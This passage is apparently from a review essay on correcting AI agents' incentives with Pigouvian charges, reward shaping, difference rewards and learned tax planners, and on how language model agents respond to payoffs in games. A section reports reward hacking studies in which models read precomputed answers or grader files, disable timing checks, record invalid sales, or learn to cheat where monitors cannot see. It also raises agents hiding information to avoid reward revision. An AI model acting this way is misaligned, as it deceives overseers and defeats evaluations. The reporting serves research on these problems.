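A platform can only block a channel it knows about. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward function to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify some of what matters to them. Designers of reward functions face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell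 and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets collecting points without finishing the race.

Courts and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" proposes research on AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way, by working out what the people affected would expect. A plain optimiser has no reason to do this. If a platform charges per request, the optimiser may send fewer but much larger requests. If the platform also charges for delay, the optimiser may still flood a volunteer's inbox.

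*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how bad the result can be when an AI system's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Because resources in the model are limited, the system improves the attributes in its objective by taking resources from the others.

The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. If these start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, the total is 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are equal, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.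 An incomplete objective can therefore look successful for some time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad overall, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The unmetered-channel example does not meet the second condition, because agents suffer from the congestion they cause, and this keeps use below 0.5 even when the charge is badly targeted. Harm that falls only on outsiders would not limit use in this way.

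Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that an agent has limited effort and gives some weight to both the designer's true goal and the measured reward. They prove that such an agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured aspect of quality, and generally puts in less.

The loss in quality may still be small. Suppose two aspects of quality matter equally, the reward measures only one, and each improves with the square root of effort. An agent that gives half its weight to the reward and half to total quality puts 80% of its effort into the measured aspect, and total quality is 5% below the best possible. If the reward gets only a tenth of the weight, the loss is about 0.1%.

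They also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because tools interact in pairs. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If a fixed share of the pairs matters and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that the designer measures tends to zero. However, most of these interactions might do little harm, and then a designer could still cover most of the total harm by measuring the worst few.

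### Do AI systems exploit the gaps?

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is when a system scores well by doing something its designers did not intend. The closest parallel to an agent escaping a charge comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. o3's program looked up the answer the scoring system had already calculated. It also disabled the step that let the system measure running time, which o3 was supposed to reduce.

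METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in every run on one AI research task. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes that task, in which o3 has to speed up a training script while keeping the trained model almost the same. The evaluation measures only the running time and the difference between the two models, so copying the original model and skipping the training scores extremely well. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

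Cheating on this set of research tasks was over 43 times as common as on the software tasks. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring function. That would be a problem for a Pigouvian charge, which normally requires agents to know exactly what they will pay for.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested leading models from 2025 in eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, the model worked in customer service and had to give every customer a link for rating it. The study measured gaming by how much more often the model withheld the link from a hostile customer than from a friendly one. In another, the model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. Every model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings.

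Training seems to contribute to gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning, and the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in a task to cheat. Telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the task, or letting them give up on the task, reduced gaming substantially but did not end it.

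*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks with files and software tools, which could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. In one run, o3 found a file meant only for the grader and copied the answers from it. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning. Each model attempted only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a measured rate of 0% does not rule out a true rate of a few per cent. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

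These results do not show that more capable models always cheat more. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, does not infer any general effect of scale from differences between models. Most of the tests also measure habits that models learned earlier, because a high test score brings them no actual reward.

But when the charge is part of the training reward, the agent gains from a lower bill. It can lower the bill by using the service less, moving its use to where the meter doesn't record it, or interfering with the meter. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of these the agent tries and is rewarded for, so an exploit that is rare at first can become common. Putting the charge in the instructions avoids this training pressure but may not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models with no training on the task earned high visible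 rewards while doing worse on safety objectives that the reward left out.

### Revising the charge

A designer can look for gaps and close them as they appear. In the example, the meter reads zero while delay per request is 0.45. Delay comes from all requests, metered or not, so the platform can infer that agents are using another channel. If it then charges 1/3 on both channels, agents return to the cheaper one and net 0.167.

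Thaman found that simple repairs of this kind, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut the rate of exploits by 88% while models completed just as many tasks as before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which repeatedly revising the system's objective is certain to help. At each step, the designer must include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and must replace the objective before the system has moved far. The system must not destroy resources for no benefit, and it must change the world slowly relative to how fast people react. If the system might destroy resources this way, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The speed condition could be hard to meet for software agents, which might find a new channel within minutes.

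The order of repairs matters too. Suppose a platform has unmetered channels with extra costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and it finds and closes the lowest-cost one first. If it keeps the charge at 1/3 throughout, the first two repairs make agents worse off, from 0.101 to 0.080 and then 0.061. Only the third repair helps, bringing them to 0.167. If the platform instead keeps the charge just below the cost of the lowest-cost open channel, and raises it after each repair, every repair brings a small improvement. In practice it would have to estimate that cost by raising the charge slowly and watching for metered use to fall faster than delay.

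Fining agents for using the unmetered channel is riskier because, although a fine raises the channel's cost, it also rewards agents for finding ways to use the channel undetected. METR similarly warns that penalising a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an agent that expects its reward to be revised might also hide the information that would prompt the revision, because it does better under the current reward.

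### Charging for harm after it happens

Liability lets the designer bill whoever caused a harm after it occurs, without listing harmful actions in advance. In the example, agents would pay for delay whichever channel they caused it through, provided the platform could trace it to them.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine liability when nobody yet knows how large the harm will be. Their model has one developer, a large population of possible users and two periods. Each user of the developer's algorithm imposes this harm on everyone. In the first period, the developer can release the algorithm fully or test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to produce information about the harm. In the second period, the developer decides whether to sell the algorithm or withdraw it. The developer may be more optimistic than the regulator,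 who can't observe the developer's beliefs.

Liability for the full harm leads the developer to the social optimum if everyone has the same beliefs, but it fails if the developer is more optimistic than society. Suppose each user will pay 10, society expects each user to cause 12 of harm to others, and the developer expects only 3. The developer expects a profit of 7 per user and releases the algorithm, although society expects to lose 2 per user.

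The regulator could instead charge the expected harm of 12 in advance, which would prevent the release. But the developer also decides how widely to test. An optimistic developer expects good news from the test, so it overvalues testing and exposes too many people. The regulator could correct the charge for this if it knew the developer's beliefs, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

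Guerreiro and colleagues then work out the best tax per user when beliefs are hidden. In the second period, the regulator has the information it needs and the tax works. It is zero if the algorithm is beneficial overall and takes all the revenue if it is harmful. In the first period, one rate has to suit developers with different beliefs, so it generally misses the optimum. Limiting the size of the test, then approving or withdrawing the algorithm, reaches the optimum. Every developer in the model wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator does, so they all choose exactly the limit, whatever they believe.

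The failure is specific to a constant tax per user. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax that jumps suddenly, confiscating the revenue of any developer that departs from the right number of users, works as well as the limit, though such a tax is in effect a limit itself. They also cite Gans (2025), which finds that advance Pigouvian taxes do reach the optimum in a model without hidden differences in belief.

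Their conclusion depends on judging outcomes by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, approval blocks useful algorithms, and nothing in the model corrects this. They accept that liability works well when disagreement is small and courts can enforce damages. Delay on a shared service comes fairly close to meeting both conditions.

Liability also deters less when the harm is larger than what the developer can pay. If damages can't exceed revenue, the developer ignores any harm above that amount. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a similar problem within a single AI agent. An assistant may treat its task as over when a dissatisfied user leaves, even though its last answer could keep harming that user. A charge that arrives after that point would not affect the assistant's choice.

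### Prices or caps

Hidden beliefs are one reason to limit quantities instead of charging for them. The economist Martin Weitzman gave another in 1974, when he compared prices and quantities in cases where firms know their own costs but the planner does not. An earlier version of the same paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), summarises his rule that setting quantities is better when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits, because small errors in the price then cause large swings in quantity. For a shared service, a cap is therefore better if marginal harm rises with use more steeply than the value of another request falls.

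In the request-rate example, a charge should do better than a cap, because for each unit of average use, marginal harm rises by 1 while the value of another request, after the agent's own delay, falls by 2. If the first requests turn out to be worth 1.2 each instead of 1, the optimal use is 0.40, and a fixed charge of 1/3 leads to 0.43. If they turn out to be worth 0.8, the optimal use is 0.27, and the same charge leads to 0.23. A cap of 1/3 keeps use at 0.33 in both cases, so its loss relative to the optimum is four times as large as the charge's.

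Where delay rises steeply with traffic, the advantage shifts from the toll to the cap. On the road whose travel time grows with the tenth power of traffic, a fixed toll set 10% too high makes the average trip one hour. A cap set 10% too high makes it 0.34 hours, and a cap set 10% too low makes it 0.31 hours, both close to the optimal 0.28.

Uncertainty about the harm alone is no reason to prefer a charge to a cap or the reverse. If the designer knows exactly how agents respond to a charge, every charge leads to a known level of use, and a cap at that level does equally well or badly. The choice matters when the designer is also unsure how agents will respond.

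Agents can also get around caps on metered use, but this does less damage than getting around a charge. Suppose the platform gives each agent a free allowance of 1/3 on the metered channel and leaves open the other channel, which has an extra cost of 0.1. Agents use their allowance and send only the excess, about 0.12 each, through the other channel. Total use is 0.45, the same as under the charge of 1/3, but agents waste much less and net 0.135 instead of 0.101. An allowance of 0.45 would remove their reason to use the other channel, and they would net 0.146, the same as with the best charge.

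## Has reward correction worked on agents trained by reinforcement learning?

Since the late 1990s, researchers have run simulations in which they subtract a charge from the reward that trains each agent. The selfish learners have often ended up at or near the social optimum, although most of the groups were small and the designer could usually see everything the agents did. Including the charge in the reward makes agents care about it, but they may still find a way around it.

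### Two reasons to change a reward

Designers often change rewards without wanting to change what the agent ends up doing. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, the agent learns slowly, so the designer adds hints along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add hints that cannot distort the goal. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*). An agent that moves from *s* to *s*′ receives an extra

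γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, what the agent receives for entering a state cancels against what it pays on leaving. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot change where it started, so its best policy is the same as before. (This Φ has nothing to do with the potential of a potential game.)

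The result extends to many agents. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that shaping of this form preserves every Nash equilibrium of a game, and that no other form does so in every game. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) proves that it also preserves the equilibria of mean field games. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that revising Φ during training can speed up or slow learning but does not change which policies are optimal.

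A Pigouvian charge cannot take this form, because it has to change the equilibrium. Suppose the designer tried to discourage heavy use of a service by giving it a lower Φ than light use. Ignoring discounting, an agent would be charged once when it switched to heavy use and refunded when it switched back to light use, however long it had stayed. A Pigouvian charge would instead apply for as long as the heavy use continued.

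Under the more general test in *ARMS* (2026), a change to rewards in a deterministic environment leaves the equilibria the same if each agent still ranks its possible courses of action in the same order, given what the others do. At the social optimum of the request-rate example, an uncharged agent gains by doubling its use from 1/3 to 2/3. With the charge, it nets 1/18 at 1/3 and 0 at 2/3, so the ranking reverses. A designer can use a charge to move the equilibrium and add shaping to help agents learn it sooner.

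### Difference rewards

The earliest corrections of the Pigouvian kind came from NASA's Ames Research Center. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, gave each agent *i* the reward

*G* − *G*₋ᵢ,

where *G* is total welfare and *G*₋ᵢ is what the total would be if agent *i* had done nothing and the others had acted as before. They called it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, and later researchers usually call it a difference reward. Agent *i* cannot affect *G*₋ᵢ, so anything it does to raise its own reward raises total welfare by the same amount.

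In the request-rate example, the difference reward is the agent's own net gain minus the delay its requests cause everyone else. In a large population this is *a* − *a*²/2 − *a*·*m* − *m*·*a*, which equals the agent's net gain after a Pigouvian charge of *m* per request. A difference reward is therefore the same correction, calculated by subtracting one total from another instead of from a formula for marginal harm.

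Wolpert and colleagues tested difference rewards on 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors has a total value of *x*·e^(−*x*/6), which is highest with six visitors. When each agent received an equal share of its own night's value, the agents spread out evenly, with 24 on each night, and total value in a typical week was 3.25. With difference rewards, six agents came on each of six nights, the other 132 crowded into the seventh, and total value rose to 13.05.

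This arrangement is optimal because there are far too many agents for all seven nights to be pleasant. It is also stable, because an agent in the crowd does almost no further harm by staying, whereas joining a night with six visitors would lower that night's total value by about 0.03.

### Why not give every agent the team's reward?

A designer who writes every agent's reward can more simply give them all *G* as a team reward, so that no agent has any reason to harm the others. When Wolpert and colleagues tried this, the agents reached the optimum, but more slowly than with difference rewards. They took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. When only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as with difference rewards. The team reward worked well in small groups and worse as the number of agents grew.

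An agent can barely detect the effect of its own action in a team reward. Suppose 10,000 agents in the request-rate example each use the service at the selfish level of 1/2, varying their use at random by about 0.1 as they explore. If one agent cuts its use to 1/3, total welfare rises by 0.07, but the random variation of all the others moves the total up and down by about 5. The agent would have to try each level of use thousands of times before it could learn much from the average result. Its difference reward rises by the same 0.07 but varies by only about 0.001, because the other agents affect this reward only through average use, which hardly changes.

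*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured this effect in a congestion game where all agents share one cost. The variance of each agent's learning signal grew almost in proportion to the number of agents, from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

They add that difference rewards and similar methods still carry noise that grows with the population. This seems to contradict the bar experiment, where performance hardly depended on the number of agents. The way the designer obtains the difference probably explains the disagreement. In the bar experiment, the exact difference depends only on attendance on the agent's own night. If the designer instead has to estimate each agent's contribution from the shared total, noise in the total affects the estimate.

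Yang and Liu's own remedy is close to a price. In their cloud-computing task, a model of the system supplies a target load for each server. Each agent receives the shared reward and a signal equal to a server's load above target multiplied by how much the agent's action adds to that load. With ten agents, this method scored −9.7, compared with about −29 for two standard methods. It still worked with 1,500 agents, where the standard methods failed to learn. However, the agents were cooperative, so the signal, like shaping, only had to help them reach a goal they already shared, without changing it.

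*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) notes that agents with separate rewards learn faster than agents with a shared team reward, but may work against each other. Correcting each agent's reward individually can avoid this problem. *COSAC* (2026) does this for teams that work in sequence, crediting each agent for its direct contribution and for its effect on the agents after it.

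Some designers manage with a team reward. *s$^3$* (2026) trains teams of language model agents by having eight teams attempt the same problem. Every member of a team gets the same credit, based on how far the team's score is above or below the average of the eight. This avoids working out who contributed what, but it requires running the whole group eight times on the same problem. A developer can do that with a team in training, but a platform cannot do it with a live population that belongs to thousands of different owners, who may not want their agents working for everyone's benefit anyway.

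### Incentives that agents give each other

Agents with different owners could reward each other. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIO agents, which learn how much reward to give others for each action. The giver loses by giving at first and benefits only after the recipient has learned to behave differently, which may take many rounds. Agents that treated giving as an ordinary action therefore learned it unreliably. A LIO agent instead calculates how its gift will change the recipient's next learning step, and how that change will affect the giver's own reward.

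Yang and colleagues tested this in a game called Escape Room. A door opens only if enough agents pull a lever. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1, and an agent that goes to the open door gets 10. If too few agents pull, any agent that moves loses 1. With two agents, one must pull, so the best total is 10 − 1 = 9. With three agents, two must pull, so the best total is 8. Ordinary selfish learners never found the solution. LIO agents came close to the optimum in both cases, with the agent at the door rewarding those at the lever.

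But unlike a planner, a LIO agent rewards others for its own benefit. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected. Their combined reward was about −3, whereas two LIO agents reached the best possible −2.

### A planner that learns the tax

The other approach is to train the tax authority too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes in detail the best-known example, the AI Economist (Zheng et al., 2022). Simulated workers learn to earn as much as they can after tax, while a planner learns which tax schedule gives the best result for society. The planner found the optimal tax in a one-step economy where that tax was known. In a richer economy with four workers who gather materials, trade and build, its schedule beat the standard economic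 formula by 8% on one measure of welfare and by 12% on another. These taxes trade off equality against output, so they are not Pigouvian charges.

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, adapted the two-level design to externalities, and Hua and colleagues published the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. LOPT stands for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax. At every step, its planner observes the state of the whole game and every agent's action and reward. It then sets a tax rate θᵢ and an allowance rate δᵢ for each agent *i*, which learns from

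*r*ᵢ − θᵢ·*r*ᵢ + δᵢ·Σⱼ θⱼ·*r*ⱼ,

where *r*ᵢ is its reward from the game. The tax is thus a share of what the agent earns, and the allowance is a share of all the revenue. The planner also controls a "bank", so it can save revenue and pay it out later. Its own reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, with a penalty if taxes and allowances do not balance. The planner and the agents learn at the same time.

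In Escape Room, LOPT quickly reached the optimum of 9 with two agents and 8 with three. (The paper prints these two figures in reverse order, but the game's rules and Yang and colleagues' results both give 9 for two agents.) The agents finished in a single step, the fastest possible. Ordinary selfish learners failed completely, selfish learners that could also give rewards did so erratically, and LIO came close but sometimes relapsed. Learning speeds are harder to compare than results, because Hua and colleagues gave LOPT's agents a learning rate ten times that of LIO's.

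In the second, harder game, Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river, and cleaning the river earns nothing. With two agents, LOPT came close to the best possible result on both a 7×7 and a 10×10 map. LIO failed to learn an efficient policy once agents could turn in any direction, which its original tests had not allowed. Several other baselines, including agents whose reward falls when outcomes are unequal, did well on the small map, but some did much worse on the larger one.

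With five agents on an 18×25 map, Hua and colleagues found that LOPT did better than three other methods: a standard learning algorithm, agents that model one another, and agents with an added reward for social curiosity. None of these baselines used a plain team reward or a difference reward. A team reward is much simpler than LOPT and works well in small groups, so it might have done just as well with five agents.

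### Who paid the tax

In the five-agent game, the agents divided the work. Two only picked apples and were taxed heavily. One only cleaned and got its reward from allowances. The other two did both, and were taxed when they picked and given allowances when they cleaned. Taxing picking and rewarding cleaning is roughly what a Pigouvian scheme should do, because cleaning helps everyone and each apple an agent picks is one that the others cannot have.

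In Escape Room, LOPT taxed the agent at the door and rewarded those at the lever. The externality in this game is positive, because in the two-agent version an agent that pulls the lever turns the other's loss of 1 into a gain of 10. A Pigouvian scheme would pay the agent at the lever a subsidy of 11 and leave the door untaxed. Hua and colleagues describe the agent at the door as causing a negative externality, but it harms nobody, since an agent that pulls the lever loses 1 whether or not anyone uses the door. LOPT's planner taxes the door because it has to fund the allowance for the agent at the lever. A 20% tax is enough, leaving 8 for the agent at the door and 1 for the agent at the lever.

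### The printed formula

LOPT also includes a formula for the ideal correction. It defines an agent's externality as the total welfare lost when that agent deviates from the optimum while the others keep to it, and it *adds* this amount to the deviating agent's reward. This can make a harmful deviation even more attractive. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If one player defects against a cooperator, the total falls from 6 to 5, so the externality is 1. Adding it raises the defector's reward from 5 to 6.

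The sign looks like a mistake, because the proof in the appendix sets the tax rate to the externality divided by the agent's reward, so the tax subtracts the externality from that reward. But subtracting the externality is still not enough.

| When the other player cooperates | No correction | Welfare loss added | Welfare loss subtracted | Other player's loss subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
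| Defect | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The defector gains 2 and the other player loses 3, so total welfare falls by 1. A charge of 1 subtracts the defector's gain from the harm, even though the defector's reward already includes that gain. Under a charge set this way, a player still defects whenever its gain is more than half the harm. A Pigouvian charge equals the other player's whole loss of 3, which makes cooperation the better choice. Cooperation is also better if the other player defects. Defecting in return then reduces the other player's payoff by 4, so after the charge it is worth 1 − 4 = −3, compared with 0 for cooperating.

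None of this affects the experiments, because the trained planner never uses the formula. It tries out tax and allowance rates and keeps those that raise total reward. But the error does undermine the claim that the planner's taxes measure each agent's externality. Those taxes led to good behaviour, but many different taxes can do that.

### Larger economies, and tax avoidance

*TaxAI* (2023) trains a far larger taxed population than LOPT does. It simulates households that work, consume and save, and a government that taxes their spending, income and assets. Rawat reports that it extends to 10,000 households and that the learned policies beat older optimisation methods. The households also learned to avoid tax.

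Rawat is inconsistent about whether the AI Economist's four workers did the same. One passage lists tax avoidance by the most skilled workers among the results, and another suggests that such a small economy could not show it. The method described is shifting income between periods, which can reduce a worker's total tax because the planner had set its highest rates on middle incomes. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 10 units of income, 50% on the next 10 and 10% on the rest. A worker who earns 20 in each of two periods pays 12 in total, while one who earns all 40 in the first period pays 8. Agents could avoid a charge on requests in the same way if its rate varied with use and they could choose when to send their requests.

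Mi and colleagues (2025), also in Rawat's survey, come closest to the mean field setting. In their simulation, a government sets a policy, 1,000 households respond to it and to the distribution of the other households, and the government learns to anticipate the response. Output per person was four times as high as under the standard tax formula and nineteen times as high as under the actual US income tax of 2022. Gains this large are hard to believe as predictions about a real economy, so the useful result is that the method could train 1,000 households at all. Gabriele and colleagues (2026) trained 529 households without a planner and reproduced the wealth distribution that mean field theory predicts. This is some evidence that a few hundred learning agents can behave like the infinite population in the theory.

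*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates several governments competing for capital that moves to wherever taxes are lower. Each government sees the wage rate, the other governments' last decisions, and averages for its richest 10% and poorest 50% of households, but no data on individual households. With two governments, the paper's method produced 4.1% more output and about 5% less inequality than a standard learning algorithm. These gains are modest, but the governments achieved them using summary data of a kind that a platform could collect.

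### Thousands of agents that keep learning

LOPT would be hard to scale up. With 10,000 agents, its planner would have to set 20,000 rates at every step, and it would have only the total reward to learn which rates had helped. The planner would therefore face the same noise problem that agents face when they learn from a team reward. Hua and colleagues leave reducing the computation to future work.

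Mean field theory suggests a way to avoid this problem, because the same schedule of charges can work for every agent if the agents are alike. In the request-rate example, the planner would have to learn only one price.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agree that guiding every agent is often impractical, and propose guiding just one. They apply this to cooperative games, where that agent's behaviour can help the others settle on the same good equilibrium. The method could not work in a mean field game, where no single agent can affect the population's overall behaviour.

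The other difficulty is that all the agents learn at once. LOPT's two theorems treat the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán explains that this is wrong while the others are still learning, as they are during LOPT's own training. Researchers often have to stage a simulation's training carefully to get through this phase. In the AI Economist, the workers adapted to random taxes before the planner began to learn. Rawat describes another simulated economy, with 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government, in which the agents learned nothing useful until the researchers trained the three groups in stages.

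A platform could phase in its charge, but it could not decide when other people's agents start or stop learning. Widmer and colleagues' steering method has a guarantee for agents that are still learning, but only if they are no-regret learners.

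## Do language model agents respond to charges as the theory requires?

In the simulations just described, the charge was part of the reward that trained the agents. A language model agent usually encounters a charge after training, in its instructions or as a price listed by a service. For the charge to work, the agent has to compare it with the value of one more request and cut back until the two are equal. Few experiments have charged language model agents for anything. Many more have put them in games where a payoff maximiser's behaviour is easy to calculate, and these show how far a designer can rely on the agents to maximise their payoffs.

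### Training reward and deployed objective

A model receives rewards only while its developer is training it. A deployed model told to maximise a payoff gives whatever response its training made likely for such instructions, which may not be the one with the highest payoff. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and these ratings favour helpful and agreeable behaviour. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, cite earlier work in which trained systems pursued a coherent but unintended goal in situations outside their training. A model that learned to share equally because raters liked fairness might likewise keep sharing where it helps nobody.

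A charge could still influence such an agent through its instructions, retraining or the owner's bill. The bill can work even if the model ignores money, because the owner can cap the agent's use or switch to another model. But this is slow, and an owner who sees only a monthly total cannot easily tell which requests were worth their price.

### Does behaviour change with the stakes?

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, varied the stakes of a game without changing its rules. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses all their remaining units with probability *p*. If the players reach the target in equal shares, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40·(1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore does best to contribute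 nothing when *p* is below 1/2 and to reach the target when *p* is above 1/2.

The study appeared in October 2026 and covered 3,950 games. It used five models of the kind companies might run in large numbers: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. When six copies of one model played together, every model except Grok contributed about 20 units per player whether the risk was 10% or 100%. Grok contributed far more than the target required. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half the games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

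The clearest test is the case where the risk is zero, so a contribution costs the giver money and helps nobody. Four of the five models still contributed, and more neutral wording made little difference. Most of them stopped or cut back sharply only when Huynh and colleagues told them, in an added sentence, that only their own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player.

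| Model | No risk | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Best for the group* | *0* | *0* | *0* | *20* |

When the goal is stated, GPT-5.6 Luna comes closest to the behaviour a charge relies on. Claude and Gemini respond to whether there is any risk, but they contribute the same at 10% risk as at 90%. Extreme risk aversion could explain the equal contributions, because a player that loses the gamble is left with nothing, but it cannot explain contributions when there is no risk.

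When asked separately, most of the models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna) usually identified the more profitable strategy and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game stayed almost the same. A platform therefore cannot find out how agents will respond to a price by asking them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from 15 standard tests of preferences. The preferences models showed in these tests did not consistently predict their choices in three social dilemmas, but their choices in one dilemma helped predict those in another.

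The models responded much more to one another than to the stakes. Huynh and colleagues also placed a single model among five scripted partners, who always gave 0, always gave 2 or always gave 4. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a perfect payoff maximiser. So showing agents how heavily others use a service might change their behaviour more than a price would.

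Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found even less sensitivity to payoffs in the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they tested in three two-player games. In one, the second player knows that the first has cooperated, and can take 90 points by defecting or 45 by cooperating. GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time, compared with 15% for people. Across six versions of this game with different payoffs, GPT-4o cooperated 90% to 100% of the time, and people 15% to 50%. Raising the stated value of a point from 50 cents to 5,000 dollars made no difference.

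OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, which work through a problem before they answer, behaved like payoff maximisers in the same games and almost never cooperated. The format may explain part of the difference from GPT-4o, which had no room to calculate because Lu and colleagues limited answers to 20 characters.

Describing GPT-4o in its instructions as purely self-interested changed its average behaviour but did not make it respond to payoffs consistently. Lu and colleagues had more success retraining it on a small set of worked examples from the first game, each showing how to calculate the most profitable choice. The retrained model behaved more like a payoff maximiser in the other two games as well.

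A developer could use this method to make agents respond to charges. An agent that has learned to consider only its own payoff will respond to a correct charge, but it will also stop holding back where nobody has set one, and as an earlier section explained, no list of charges covers every harm.

### The same model with different records of the past

GPT-4o came much closer to payoff-maximising behaviour in a routing experiment by Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025, *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*). They used the same August 2024 version but asked it to think step by step. Eighteen agents each chose a route through a small road network, 40 times in a row. At first there were two routes, and taking either one cost an agent 210 plus 10 for every agent on it. In equilibrium, nine agents take each route and each agent's cost is 300.

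In a second network, a free bridge lets drivers combine the two congestible stretches and avoid both fixed costs of 210. Taking the bridge is never worse for an individual, so in equilibrium all 18 agents take it and each has a cost of 360. The extra road makes everybody worse off, a result known as Braess's paradox. The average cost is lowest, at about 298, when only two to four agents take the bridge. A toll of 100 on the bridge would lead payoff maximisers to that outcome.

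Goodyear and colleagues found that changing only how the prompt presented past rounds had a very large effect on how many agents took the bridge, but they did not test tolls.

| What each agent saw | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, and its own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, and its own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

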